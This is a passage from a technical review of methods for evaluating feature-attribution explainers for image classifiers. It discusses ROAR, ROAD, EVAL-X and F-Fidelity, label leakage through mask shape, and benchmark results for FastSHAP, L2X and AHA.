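Excitation Backprop traces a class score back through the classifier's layers. The masking network beats both gradient-based methods and comes close to the human-drawn boxes, so its masks must usually mark a compact region that GoogLeNet can recognise without relying on the fill. This is good evidence that the network doesn't usually produce faint patterns like the one on the tabby cat.

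The score rewards small crops as well as recognisable ones. The central box beats the whole image by 0.721, but 0.693 of that comes from halving the area, and the classifier is hardly more confident about the box than about the whole image.

Cropping also discards everything about the mask except its outer limits. An adversarial pattern confined to the cat's body could have the same bounding rectangle as a perfect outline of the cat, and would then get the same score. The rectangle may also include background that the mask left out. Finally, the test doesn't measure whether hiding the region would destroy the prediction.

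The crop score can also favour explainers trained on a similar objective. When Phang and colleagues trained masking networks with one loss term at a time, the one trained on a fixed classifier with only a keep term scored best. They attribute this to the similarity between that term and the crop score.

### Carrying the mask to another classifier

Trying a mask on other classifiers can help show whether it is adversarial, because a pattern tuned to one classifier's weaknesses may fail on another, whereas hiding the object should affect any classifier that relies on it. Żołna and colleagues' results show why this test is hard to interpret. Most of their 37 classifiers failed on images masked by the network trained against a fixed classifier, even though changing the fill showed that much of the evidence was still there. Twenty of the 37 had the same ResNet-50 architecture as the fixed classifier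 but were trained from different starting weights, and the rest were other convolutional networks. Similar classifiers can share weaknesses, so a mask that works on several of them could still be adversarial.

Schinagl and colleagues tested whether AHA's explainers transfer between ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. They used maps from an explainer trained for one classifier to hide and restore parts of photographs shown to the other, and did the same with maps from MDA's image-by-image search. The table gives insertion minus deletion (higher is better) on correctly classified photographs.

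| Tested on | Method | Made for this classifier | Made for the other | Made for the other, then refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | AHA | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.739 |
| ViT-B/16 | MDA | 0.624 | 0.473 | – |
| ViT-B/32 | AHA | 0.723 | 0.683 | 0.737 |
| ViT-B/32 | MDA | 0.708 | 0.612 | – |

AHA's score falls by 9% on ViT-B/16 and by 6% on ViT-B/32, while MDA's falls by 24% and 14%. This supports the idea that a trained network adapts less to the quirks of one classifier than a separate search for each photograph does. However, MDA ranks whole patches, and ViT-B/32's patches are four times as large as ViT-B/16's. Its maps for ViT-B/32 may be too coarse to do well on ViT-B/16, which would explain part of the larger drop.

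Three refinement steps on the new classifier more than recover AHA's loss, but the table's comparison is with an unrefined explainer. On MDA's test, where AHA's ordinary score for ViT-B/16 was almost the same as in the table (0.716), refining the classifier's own explainer raised the score to 0.756. So the transferred explainer still seems to lag slightly behind the classifier's own when both are refined.

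The small drops make it unlikely that AHA's scores depend mainly on patterns that work on only one set of weights, but they don't rule out patterns that exploit weaknesses common to both transformers. Evaluating the maps on a convolutional network such as ConvNeXt would be a harder test, because convolutional networks process images differently and may have different weaknesses.

A drop in score when the maps are tested on a second classifier doesn't prove that they were adversarial. Two classifiers can rely on different parts of the same object, in which case a faithful explanation of one should score worse on the other. An explainer that only outlined the main object might transfer with almost no loss, but it would reveal little about either classifier.

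## What does retraining on masked inputs measure?

When a classifier does badly on masked photographs, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar look of the images. Changing the fill or trying a second classifier doesn't fully separate these causes, because both classifiers learned from complete photographs. Training a new classifier on the masked photographs makes them familiar. If its accuracy is still low, the hidden pixels must have carried information that the visible ones lack.

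### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", and published the final version in 2019. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by attribution.
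3. Replace the top share, for example 30%, with the mean colour in both the training and the test images.
4. Train a new classifier from random starting weights on the altered training images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels and hid between 10% and 90% of each image. They also tested a variant that keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. The two procedures required 540 altered data sets in total, and they trained five classifiers on each, or 2,700 in all.

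Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. About 63 of the 76 points the original classifier lost therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, and about 13 came from lost information.

The main finding of 2019 was that three popular gradient methods did no better than a random order. These are the results for ImageNet:

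| Ranking method | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

Guided Backprop is a modified gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad each combine 15 gradient maps computed from copies of the image with random noise added. These two were far better than the other methods at removing information, and Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects.

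The right-hand column almost reverses the order, with Guided Backprop first and VarGrad worse than random. Hooker and colleagues put little weight on this column because most methods score within a narrow range. But if both columns measured how well a method finds the pixels the classifier used, they should roughly agree.

### Information in the data or use by the model

ROAR evaluates a different classifier from the one the attributions explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the remaining pixels may hold the same information.

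ROAR can fail on images made of two identical copies side by side, like those of Żołna and colleagues. Suppose a classifier uses only the left copy, and an attribution correctly marks it. After the left half is removed, a new classifier can learn from the right half and reach the same accuracy, so ROAR gives a perfectly faithful explanation the worst possible score.

Hooker and colleagues suggest removing larger and larger shares of the input and looking for a sharp drop in accuracy, which would show that a set of redundant features has run out. In this example, accuracy would drop only when the right copy is removed, although the original classifier never used it. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a model chose one class over another, describes ROAR as indicating the key features of the data set more than measuring a particular model.

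ROAR can also give a high score to attributions that contain no information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a workshop in 2026) describes images of two pixels, each on or off at random, where the label is the value of pixel 1. One attribution method ranks either pixel 1 or pixel 2 first, depending on the model. A fixed rule that always ranks pixel 1 first does not depend on the model, but it gets the best possible ROAR score because the retrained classifier can only guess the label once pixel 1 is removed.

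Song and colleagues found a similar effect on real photographs. They blurred attribution maps, or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither step uses the image or the classifier, so neither can add information about the classifier. In 81 comparisons (three data sets, nine maps and three removal shares), blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 and taking the local maximum in 74, though some of the differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing improved one method's ROAR result.

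The likely reason is that a solid hole destroys more information than scattered ones. Song and colleagues removed random parts of bird photographs and retrained:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Masking scattered pixels leaves a coarse version of the whole picture, while masking a rectangle can hide the entire bird. This may also explain much of why VarGrad did well when its top-ranked pixels were removed but poorly when only the top 10% were kept, since a small solid piece of an object shows less than sparse pixels from across the photograph.

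Learned explainers usually produce smooth, compact masks because they use smoothness penalties and coarse grids. ROAR would therefore score these masks above speckled gradient maps even if the explainers ignored the classifier. A random rectangle of the same size would be a fairer baseline than a random order of pixels, which is too weak.

### Information in the shape of the hole

A retrained classifier can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task with the classes "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good attribution marks the object, and removing the object leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained classifier can classify the image correctly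 from the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and the attribution gets a bad score.

They separate the effects using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling the hole. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the part of that information missing from the filled image.

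In the left-or-right task, the first term is 0 because the object has been removed, and the second is 1 bit because the mask reveals the answer. If the fill is a black patch, the whole mask is visible in the image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill blends in so well that nobody can find the hole, the third term is 1 bit and the total is correctly 0.

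Masks can leak a lot of class information. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks from gradient-based methods on CIFAR-10, without any pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one method, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on complete images. When the missing pixels were filled with the mean colour, a small network could identify them almost perfectly.

Leaked information raises the retrained classifier's accuracy. This lowers an attribution method's score when the test removes its top pixels and raises it when the test keeps them. A smoothed version of integrated gradients, for example, ranked last of four methods when the top pixels were removed and first when they were kept. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.01, so the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

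### ROAD

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to make the removed pixels harder to detect. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), treats each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have brightness 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 and the diagonal ones are all 0.6, the missing pixel gets a brightness of 3.0/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.7.

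When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their values depend on each other, so ROAD solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise, because a classifier could otherwise detect the exact averages. Rong and colleagues call this noisy linear imputation.

With this fill, the rank correlation between the method rankings from removing the most important pixels first and from removing the least important first rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 in one removal order and 0.94 in the other, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed fill. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method on CIFAR-10 from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

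Another advantage of skipping retraining is that ROAD measures the original classifier, not a new one that may use different pixels. But agreement between two versions of a test doesn't show that either is right. Song and colleagues found that blurring the attribution maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved ROAR scores. Filling in removed pixels by averaging their neighbours works best when those pixels are scattered. Across a large solid hole, it can produce only a smooth patch, which may still be unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

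### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., AAAI 2026) gives another reason for the poor results of gradient methods. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so those with negative attributions stay until the end. These pixels often lie on the object and contain a lot of information about the class.

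This can happen even when the attribution is correct. Suppose a patch of grey fur adds 1 to a classifier's score for "husky" and 2 to its score for "wolf", and the two scores would otherwise be equal. After softmax, the fur lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.5 to e/(e + e²), or about 0.27. The fur's attribution for "husky" is therefore negative, so ROAR leaves the fur in place. A new classifier can then use it to rule out every class except huskies and wolves.

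Hooker and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they squared the attributions, which ranks pixels by the size of their attributions regardless of sign, all three gradient methods did slightly better than random. So the sign accounts for part of the 2019 finding, but squaring a single map still did much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top pixels and retrain, a method they call KEAR. This tests whether the pixels an explanation selects are useful, without requiring that the rest be useless. They also propose a variant, KAFT-C, which starts from the original classifier and trains only its final layer on the masked images. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, the classifier is also less able to start using evidence it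 previously ignored.

On three small image data sets with 90% of the features removed, ROAR rated the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all worse than random. In the tests that keep the top pixels, integrated gradients came first on all three data sets. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues combined KAFT-C with a test that removes the pixels with the largest attributions of either sign, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves:

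| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Larger values are better. Integrated gradients almost failed on the transformer, perhaps because opposing contributions cancel along the straight path it uses. Adding noise to the path restored its performance.

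Cai and colleagues chose the methods in their small experiments partly because theory predicts that integrated gradients will win, and they treat agreement with that prediction as evidence for their tests. This is weak support, since a test should be able to show that the theory is wrong. The failure on the transformer is more reassuring because they did not design the experiment to produce it. A more serious worry is that masks whose shape reveals the class score better on tests that keep the top pixels. Training only the final layer probably limits this effect but doesn't rule it out.

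### How one pixel can encode a digit

Some learned explainers leak the class because their training rewards it, whereas gradient methods do so by accident. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) studies two such learned explainers, L2X and INVASE. Each trains two networks together. A selector takes the complete input and chooses which features to show, and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. Training rewards both networks when the predictor is right. L2X selects a fixed number of features, while INVASE penalizes each feature selected.

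On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy when the selector could show the predictor only one of an image's 784 pixels. A single pixel's brightness can't identify a digit that reliably, so the information must have come from the pixel's position. The selector classifies the digit and chooses, for example, one pixel when the image is a 3 and another when it is an 8. The predictor learns which position stands for which digit. Jethani and colleagues call this encoding, and it makes the highlighted pixel useless as an explanation.

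They also prove that encoding is the best strategy when the complete input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and each extra feature is penalized. Under these conditions, the best possible selector and predictor show at most one feature per input. In the proof, the mask serves as a code for the label. An image with 784 pixels has 784 possible single-pixel masks, far more than are needed to give each of ten digits its own. Showing more pixels would increase the penalty without improving accuracy.

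A longer code can also represent uncertainty. There are 307,721 possible masks that show at most two of the 784 pixels, and each could stand for a different set of class probabilities without the predictor needing any pixel values.

A milder form of encoding hides features that determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, a heart scan may be the best evidence of the risk of death if troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if troponin is normal. The selector can show the predictor the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others, so its choice reveals the troponin result without showing it. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best selector leaves such a feature out. In three artificial data sets with a feature of this kind, L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%, although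 it mattered for all of them.

Retraining doesn't detect whether an explainer encodes the label in its choice of pixels. If we train a new classifier on L2X's one-pixel images, it can learn the same code as the original predictor and be about as accurate, so a test that keeps the selected pixels would give L2X a good score. ROAR usually removes the selected pixels instead. Here that would leave the other 783 pixels, so accuracy would hardly change and L2X would score poorly. An explainer that doesn't encode the label would also score poorly if it could select only one pixel.

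### An evaluator trained on random masks

The evaluator model that Jethani and colleagues propose, EVAL-X, never trains on any explainer's masks. Instead, it learns to predict the label from inputs with random features hidden. A coin toss decides whether to show each feature, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y\mid m(x,r))\big]$$

where q is the evaluator's probability for the correct label y, r is the random mask and m(x, r) is the masked input. The mask does not depend on the image, so its shape contains no information about the label and the evaluator has no code to learn. At the optimum, q is the true probability of the label given the visible features, for every possible subset. One evaluator can score any number of explainers, whereas ROAR needs new classifiers for each.

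Jethani and colleagues use the same idea in an explainer called REAL-X. It also has a selector and a predictor, but the predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs. The selector then learns to choose a small set of features from which this predictor can identify the label. Since the predictor never adapts to the selector, the two can't learn a shared code. On the three artificial data sets, REAL-X always selected the feature that determines which others matter, though it also selected somewhat more irrelevant features than INVASE.

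These are the results for handwritten digits. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains both networks together, as L2X does.

| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to L2X, because Jethani and colleagues chose the settings that showed the fewest features while keeping each explainer's own accuracy within 5% of a model that used the full image. An explainer that encodes well can meet this condition with one pixel. L2X might have scored much better under EVAL-X if it had shown 50 pixels.

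REAL-X's own drop of 7.1 points needs a different explanation. Its predictor and EVAL-X learn the same task from the same kind of random masks, so they should make similar predictions. But the selector trained only against REAL-X's predictor, so it has probably learned to choose masks on which that predictor is too optimistic, as we would expect from a search explainer. A separate evaluator reveals this problem, so an explainer's score from its own predictor or surrogate should not count as evidence of its quality.

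On chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, where guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the four explainers on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. The ranking supports the claim that REAL-X shows real evidence, but it measures plausibility to doctors, not faithfulness to a model.

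EVAL-X removes the leak through the mask's shape, but as described it learns from the labels, so it still measures information in the data. A feature that the target model ignores can improve EVAL-X's predictions. Training the evaluator to match the target model's outputs brings it closer to that model, but it still credits features that duplicate the ones the model uses, as FastSHAP's surrogate does.

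### Masks the evaluator hardly ever meets

The proof that EVAL-X learns the correct probability for every subset assumes that each subset has some chance of appearing in training. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, this chance can be extremely small. If each pixel is shown with probability 0.5, masks show 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of √(784 × 0.25) = 14. The table shows how far other masks are from this average.

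| Pixels shown | Share of the image | Standard deviations below the average |
|---|---|---|
| 392 | 50% | 0 |
| 314 | 40% | 5.6 |
| 196 | 25% | 14.0 |
| 78 | 10% | 22.4 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 27.9 |

Almost every training mask shows between 43% and 57% of the image. The chance of drawing a mask that shows exactly one pixel is about 1 in 10²³³, so EVAL-X has never trained on an input like the ones L2X produces. EVAL-X was meant to fix the original classifier's problem with unfamiliar inputs, but it has the same problem on these masks.

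Jethani and colleagues recognise that one model may not cover every subset of features well, and tested this on the artificial data. Those inputs have 11 features and therefore 2,048 subsets, few enough to train a separate model for each. They treated the separate models as correct and compared AUROC scores. AUROC measures how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

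| Explainer | First data set: EVAL-X | First data set: separate models | Third data set: EVAL-X | Third data set: separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.873 | 0.876 |
| BASE-X | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| L2X | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.848 | 0.849 |
| INVASE | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.868 | 0.870 |

EVAL-X always gave slightly lower scores, by 0.027 at most. The order of the explainers was the same, except that L2X and INVASE changed places on the first data set.

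This is a good result for 11 features, but it doesn't resolve the objection for 784 features. With 10,000 training inputs, each of the 2,048 subsets comes up about five times in every pass through the data, so this evaluator is trained on all the masks. A more relevant test would be to train separate classifiers for a few extreme masks on the digits, such as one fixed set of 10 pixels, and compare them with EVAL-X.

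The 11.4% may underestimate what the chosen pixels reveal. A bright pixel in an unusual place can make some digits more likely than others, and an evaluator trained on nearly empty images could use this. The case against L2X still holds because it rests on the 96.0%, which no classifier could reach from one pixel's brightness unless the choice of pixel encoded the digit.

Training could cover all mask sizes equally by drawing the number of visible features at random before choosing which ones to show, as ViT Shapley's surrogate does. But random masks are scattered, while explainers tend to show or hide solid regions, and in the bird photographs these two kinds of mask affect the available information very differently. An evaluator for learned explainers should probably also train on random rectangles and blobs of many sizes. These masks would still be independent of the image, so they would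 not leak the class.

### Removing less

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (*F-Fidelity*, 2024) take the opposite approach and limit the test to masks like those in training. They fine-tune a copy of the target model on inputs with up to a fraction β of the features randomly removed. To test an explanation, they randomly remove some of the features it marks as important, up to the same limit.

Suppose the limit β on removed pixels is 10% of 784, or 78, and an explanation marks 200 pixels. A test that removes half of the marked pixels would remove 100, but the limit reduces this to 78, chosen at random. The score is the resulting drop in accuracy, which should be large. A second test removes up to 78 of the other 584 pixels, and the drop should be small.

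Fine-tuning does not use any explanations, so the model can't learn a code from them, and the same fine-tuned model can be used for all explainers. Fine-tuning also starts from the target model's weights, which probably keeps the new model closer to the target than training from scratch would. But the limit controls only how many pixels are missing, so 78 missing pixels in one small region still look different from 78 spread over the whole image.

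F-Fidelity therefore can't test large removals. If a dog fills 30% of a photograph and the removal limit is 10%, most of the dog always stays visible, and the prediction may stay the same whichever pixels the explanation marks. A keep term in an explainer's loss is meant to make a small region sufficient for the prediction on its own, and F-Fidelity can't show whether it does.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the output of existing explainers, so they knew the correct order in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests did on images, time series and text. The ordinary test without fine-tuning sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. However, noise also breaks up smooth maps, so a test that merely favours compact masks could get the order right too. This check therefore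 doesn't show that F-Fidelity can compare two different kinds of explainer fairly.

### Explainers that know the label

Even a perfect evaluator can give inflated scores if the explainer has access to the correct answer. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note that includes the words "denies chest pain". Given the complete note, the probability that the patient returns to hospital is 55%. Hiding the word "denies" could raise it to 80%.

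Suppose the patient did return, and the explainer produces an attribution for that class. It gives "denies" a low score because the word counts against the class, so the evaluator receives the note without it. The evaluator's log-probability for the correct label rises from ln 0.55 = −0.60 to ln 0.80 = −0.22, and part of the note seems to predict better than the whole. For a patient who did not return, the explainer could hide evidence that the patient would return. The 2023 paper proves that hiding evidence against the correct label can raise the average score above that of the complete inputs, and reports that this happens with popular methods on clinical data.

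Random training masks don't prevent this, because the explainer uses the label to choose which words the evaluator receives. The evaluator gives the right probability for those words without relying on a code. The simplest precaution is to request explanations for the class the model predicts, without using the label. On average, the explanation then can't contain more information about the true label than the input does, although it can still make the predicted class look too certain.

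A stricter solution is to prefer explanations that preserve the probabilities of all the classes. If the complete note gives two classes probabilities of 55% and 45%, a version that gives 80% and 20% has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.16 from it, while one that keeps the original probabilities has a divergence of zero. REAL-X works in a similar way, since its selector chooses one mask per input without receiving the class. The 2023 paper also introduces FastSHAP-KL, which computes Shapley values for this divergence rather than for the probability of one class.

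## How do learned explainers rank when they are scored by retrained models?

When Jethani and colleagues introduced FastSHAP, they scored it and CXPlain with an evaluator model. They trained the evaluator to reproduce the target model's output on photographs with random parts hidden, whereas EVAL-X learns from the labels. For each of 1,000 photographs, they recorded the class that the target model predicted and used each explanation method to rank the 196 patches.

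The exclusion and inclusion scores work like deletion and insertion, except that the curves show how often the evaluator predicts the same class as the target model. A better explainer has a lower exclusion score and a higher inclusion score.

| Method | Imagenette, exclusion | Imagenette, inclusion | CIFAR-10, exclusion | CIFAR-10, inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
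| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP with a fixed fill | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| CXPlain | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

FastSHAP has the best exclusion score on both data sets and does fairly well on inclusion. It still beat most other methods by a large margin with a quarter of the Imagenette training photographs (about 2,400), and it remained competitive with a tenth.

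Grad-CAM nearly equals FastSHAP on exclusion for Imagenette, even though it needs no training. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead when Jethani and colleagues measured the log-odds of the predicted class instead of agreement (7.77 against 7.98, where lower is better). FastSHAP has a clear lead on CIFAR-10.

Grad-CAM may benefit from the shape of its maps, which are smooth and compact. Song and colleagues found, using bird photographs, that one solid hole destroys far more information than scattered holes. A smooth blob over the middle of a photograph might therefore do well on exclusion regardless of which parts of the photograph the classifier used. A baseline that ranked patches by their distance from the centre would show how large this effect is, but the comparison doesn't include one.

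CXPlain has the lowest inclusion score on both data sets, although its confidence intervals overlap with SmoothGrad's. For comparison, a random ranking should have equal exclusion and inclusion scores, because hiding a random 30% of the patches is the same as showing a random 70%. SmoothGrad's scores on Imagenette are nearly equal, at 0.72 and 0.73. If its ranking there is nearly random, CXPlain's top patches are about as informative on their own as randomly chosen ones, even though hiding them does more damage.

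This pattern fits the way CXPlain learns. Its training targets measure the effect of hiding one patch while all the others stay visible. The exclusion test begins the same way, but the inclusion test begins with an almost empty photograph, which the targets never cover. In the film review, for example, CXPlain ranks the exclamation mark first, but on its own it gives a score of only 0.2, while either adjective alone gives 0.8.

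KernelSHAP with the surrogate estimates the same Shapley values as FastSHAP, but it does better on inclusion and worse on exclusion. Jethani and colleagues found KernelSHAP's maps noisy, and noise scatters the top-ranked patches across the photograph. Showing scattered patches reveals a little of each region, and hiding them leaves no large area covered, which could explain both results. If so, these scores depend on where the top-ranked patches fall as well as on how accurately the explainer estimates their importance.

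### Does the evaluator favour FastSHAP?

Jethani and colleagues trained the evaluator in almost the same way as FastSHAP's surrogate, so FastSHAP learns from nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Grad-CAM instead uses gradients of the original classifier on complete photographs.

The evaluator and the surrogate differ mainly in their training masks. The evaluator's masks are drawn uniformly from all subsets of features, while the surrogate's follow the Shapley kernel. If both sets of masks hide whole patches, as the test does, about 96% of the evaluator's masks show between 84 and 112 of the 196 patches. About 5% of the surrogate's masks fall in that range, and about 62% show at most 19 patches or hide at most 19.

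The two models were therefore trained on very different photographs and probably make different errors, which lowers the risk that FastSHAP scores well by exploiting a flaw they share. But the range from 84 to 112 patches covers only a seventh of each curve, so most of an explanation's score comes from photographs unlike those the evaluator was trained on.

Comparing the two versions of KernelSHAP, which differ only in their value function, gives a rough idea of how much the surrogate helps. Replacing the fixed fill with the surrogate improves exclusion by 0.07 and inclusion by 0.05 on Imagenette, and by 0.10 and 0.08 on CIFAR-10. FastSHAP leads CXPlain by only slightly more than this on Imagenette, 0.09 and 0.07, and by 0.14 and 0.07 on CIFAR-10. CXPlain normally learns from a fixed fill, so much of FastSHAP's lead could come from the surrogate rather than from using Shapley values instead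 of single removals.

That advantage may be fair, because an explainer that learns from a surrogate may identify the evidence better if the classifier responds erratically to black patches. The advantage could also come from the similarity between the surrogate and the evaluator, and the test can't separate the two explanations. However, that similarity can't explain why FastSHAP beats KernelSHAP with the surrogate by 0.10 and 0.12 on exclusion, because both methods use the same surrogate.

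### AHA under ROAD

Search explainers are rewarded most for exploiting unfamiliar inputs, but there is less evidence on how they score with retrained models. Pan and colleagues tested FEX on the original classifier and against human-drawn outlines of objects, while Dabkowski and Gal used localisation and cropping. Neither paper reports a ROAR or evaluator-model test, nor do Schinagl and colleagues for AHA. Schwab and Karlen did not use ROAR on CXPlain either, so its only score from such a test comes from Jethani and colleagues' comparison.

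The gap matters most for FEX, because its reward comes from the original classifier's output on nearly empty images, and the same classifier is then used to score its explanations. FEX and FastSHAP could rank differently if they were scored with a model trained on masked images.

For AHA, the closest substitute for retraining is ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels instead and gave Rong and colleagues rankings similar to those from retraining. Schinagl and colleagues ran ROAD on the 5,000 high-confidence photographs from MDA's test, with ViT-B/16 as the classifier. Each score in the table is the difference between two areas, and higher is better.

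| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, single pass | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 | 0.174 |

AHA stays first under ROAD, but its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012. MDA, which optimises the deletion and insertion scores separately for each image, falls from second to third. AHA and MDA both optimise these scores, and both do worse relative to TIS, which optimises neither. This suggests that part of their advantage comes from adapting to how the ordinary test hides pixels.

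AHA's leads over TIS on the two tests can be compared only roughly. The ordinary test tracks the probability of one class, with a black fill for deletion and a blur for insertion, while ROAD was designed to track accuracy and uses its own fill for both removal orders. The ROAD scores are also closer together, with the four methods spanning 0.092, compared with 0.230 on the ordinary test. AHA's lead covers 66% of the range on the ordinary test and 13% under ROAD, so it shrinks a great deal even relative to the spread of scores. Schinagl and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the ROAD lead of 0.012 could be a tie.

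The gap between AHA and TIS changes most on the insertion side. AHA's insertion score is 0.101 higher than TIS's on the ordinary test, but only 0.003 higher (0.715 against 0.712) on the corresponding ROAD test, which removes the least important pixels first. When the most important pixels are removed first, lower scores are better, and AHA scores 0.160 against TIS's 0.169. That gap is 0.009, compared with 0.049 on the ordinary deletion test.

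The choice of test also made AHA's original lead unusually large. On all 50,000 validation photographs, TIS had the better combined score with black, mean-colour and blurred fills. The near-tie under ROAD is closer to that result than to AHA's large lead on MDA's test. Some of the lead had already disappeared when the photographs and fills changed, so these results don't show that most of AHA's performance comes from exploiting unfamiliar inputs.

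AHA's ROAD scores may still be too high. Song and colleagues found that blurring attribution maps usually improved their ROAD scores, and AHA's training encourages smooth maps. Schinagl and colleagues ran ROAD only on AHA's single-pass maps, so it is unclear how much of the gain from refinement would remain under ROAD.

### The MAS scores

MDA ranks first on MAS, as expected, because it sets both the order and the size of its attributions to maximise such scores. AHA scores nearly as high without optimising MAS, and about twice as high as TIS.

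But MAS gives very different results from another measure that depends on attribution sizes. When Schinagl and colleagues used the maps to darken each photograph, confidence on the full validation set fell by 48.7% for MDA but only 11.2% for TIS. A smaller drop is better, so TIS does well on this test and MDA, which does best on MAS, does badly. TIS's low MAS score therefore doesn't show that its attribution sizes are wrong in general. MAS also doesn't address the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

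Transfer between models gives mixed evidence that refinement overfits the score it optimises, insertion minus deletion. When Schinagl and colleagues transferred the ViT-B/32 explainer to ViT-B/16, refinement raised insertion minus deletion by 0.089 but MAS by only 0.010, from 0.417 to 0.427, so almost all of the improvement was specific to the optimised score. When they transferred the ViT-B/16 explainer to ViT-B/32, the two gains were similar, at 0.054 on insertion minus deletion and 0.046 on MAS.

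### Explanations that leak the class

The hospital note in *Don't be fooled* showed how an explainer that has access to the correct label can get an inflated score, even from a perfect evaluator. FastSHAP is vulnerable to this because it produces a separate attribution for each class, as do LIME, Grad-CAM and most other common methods.

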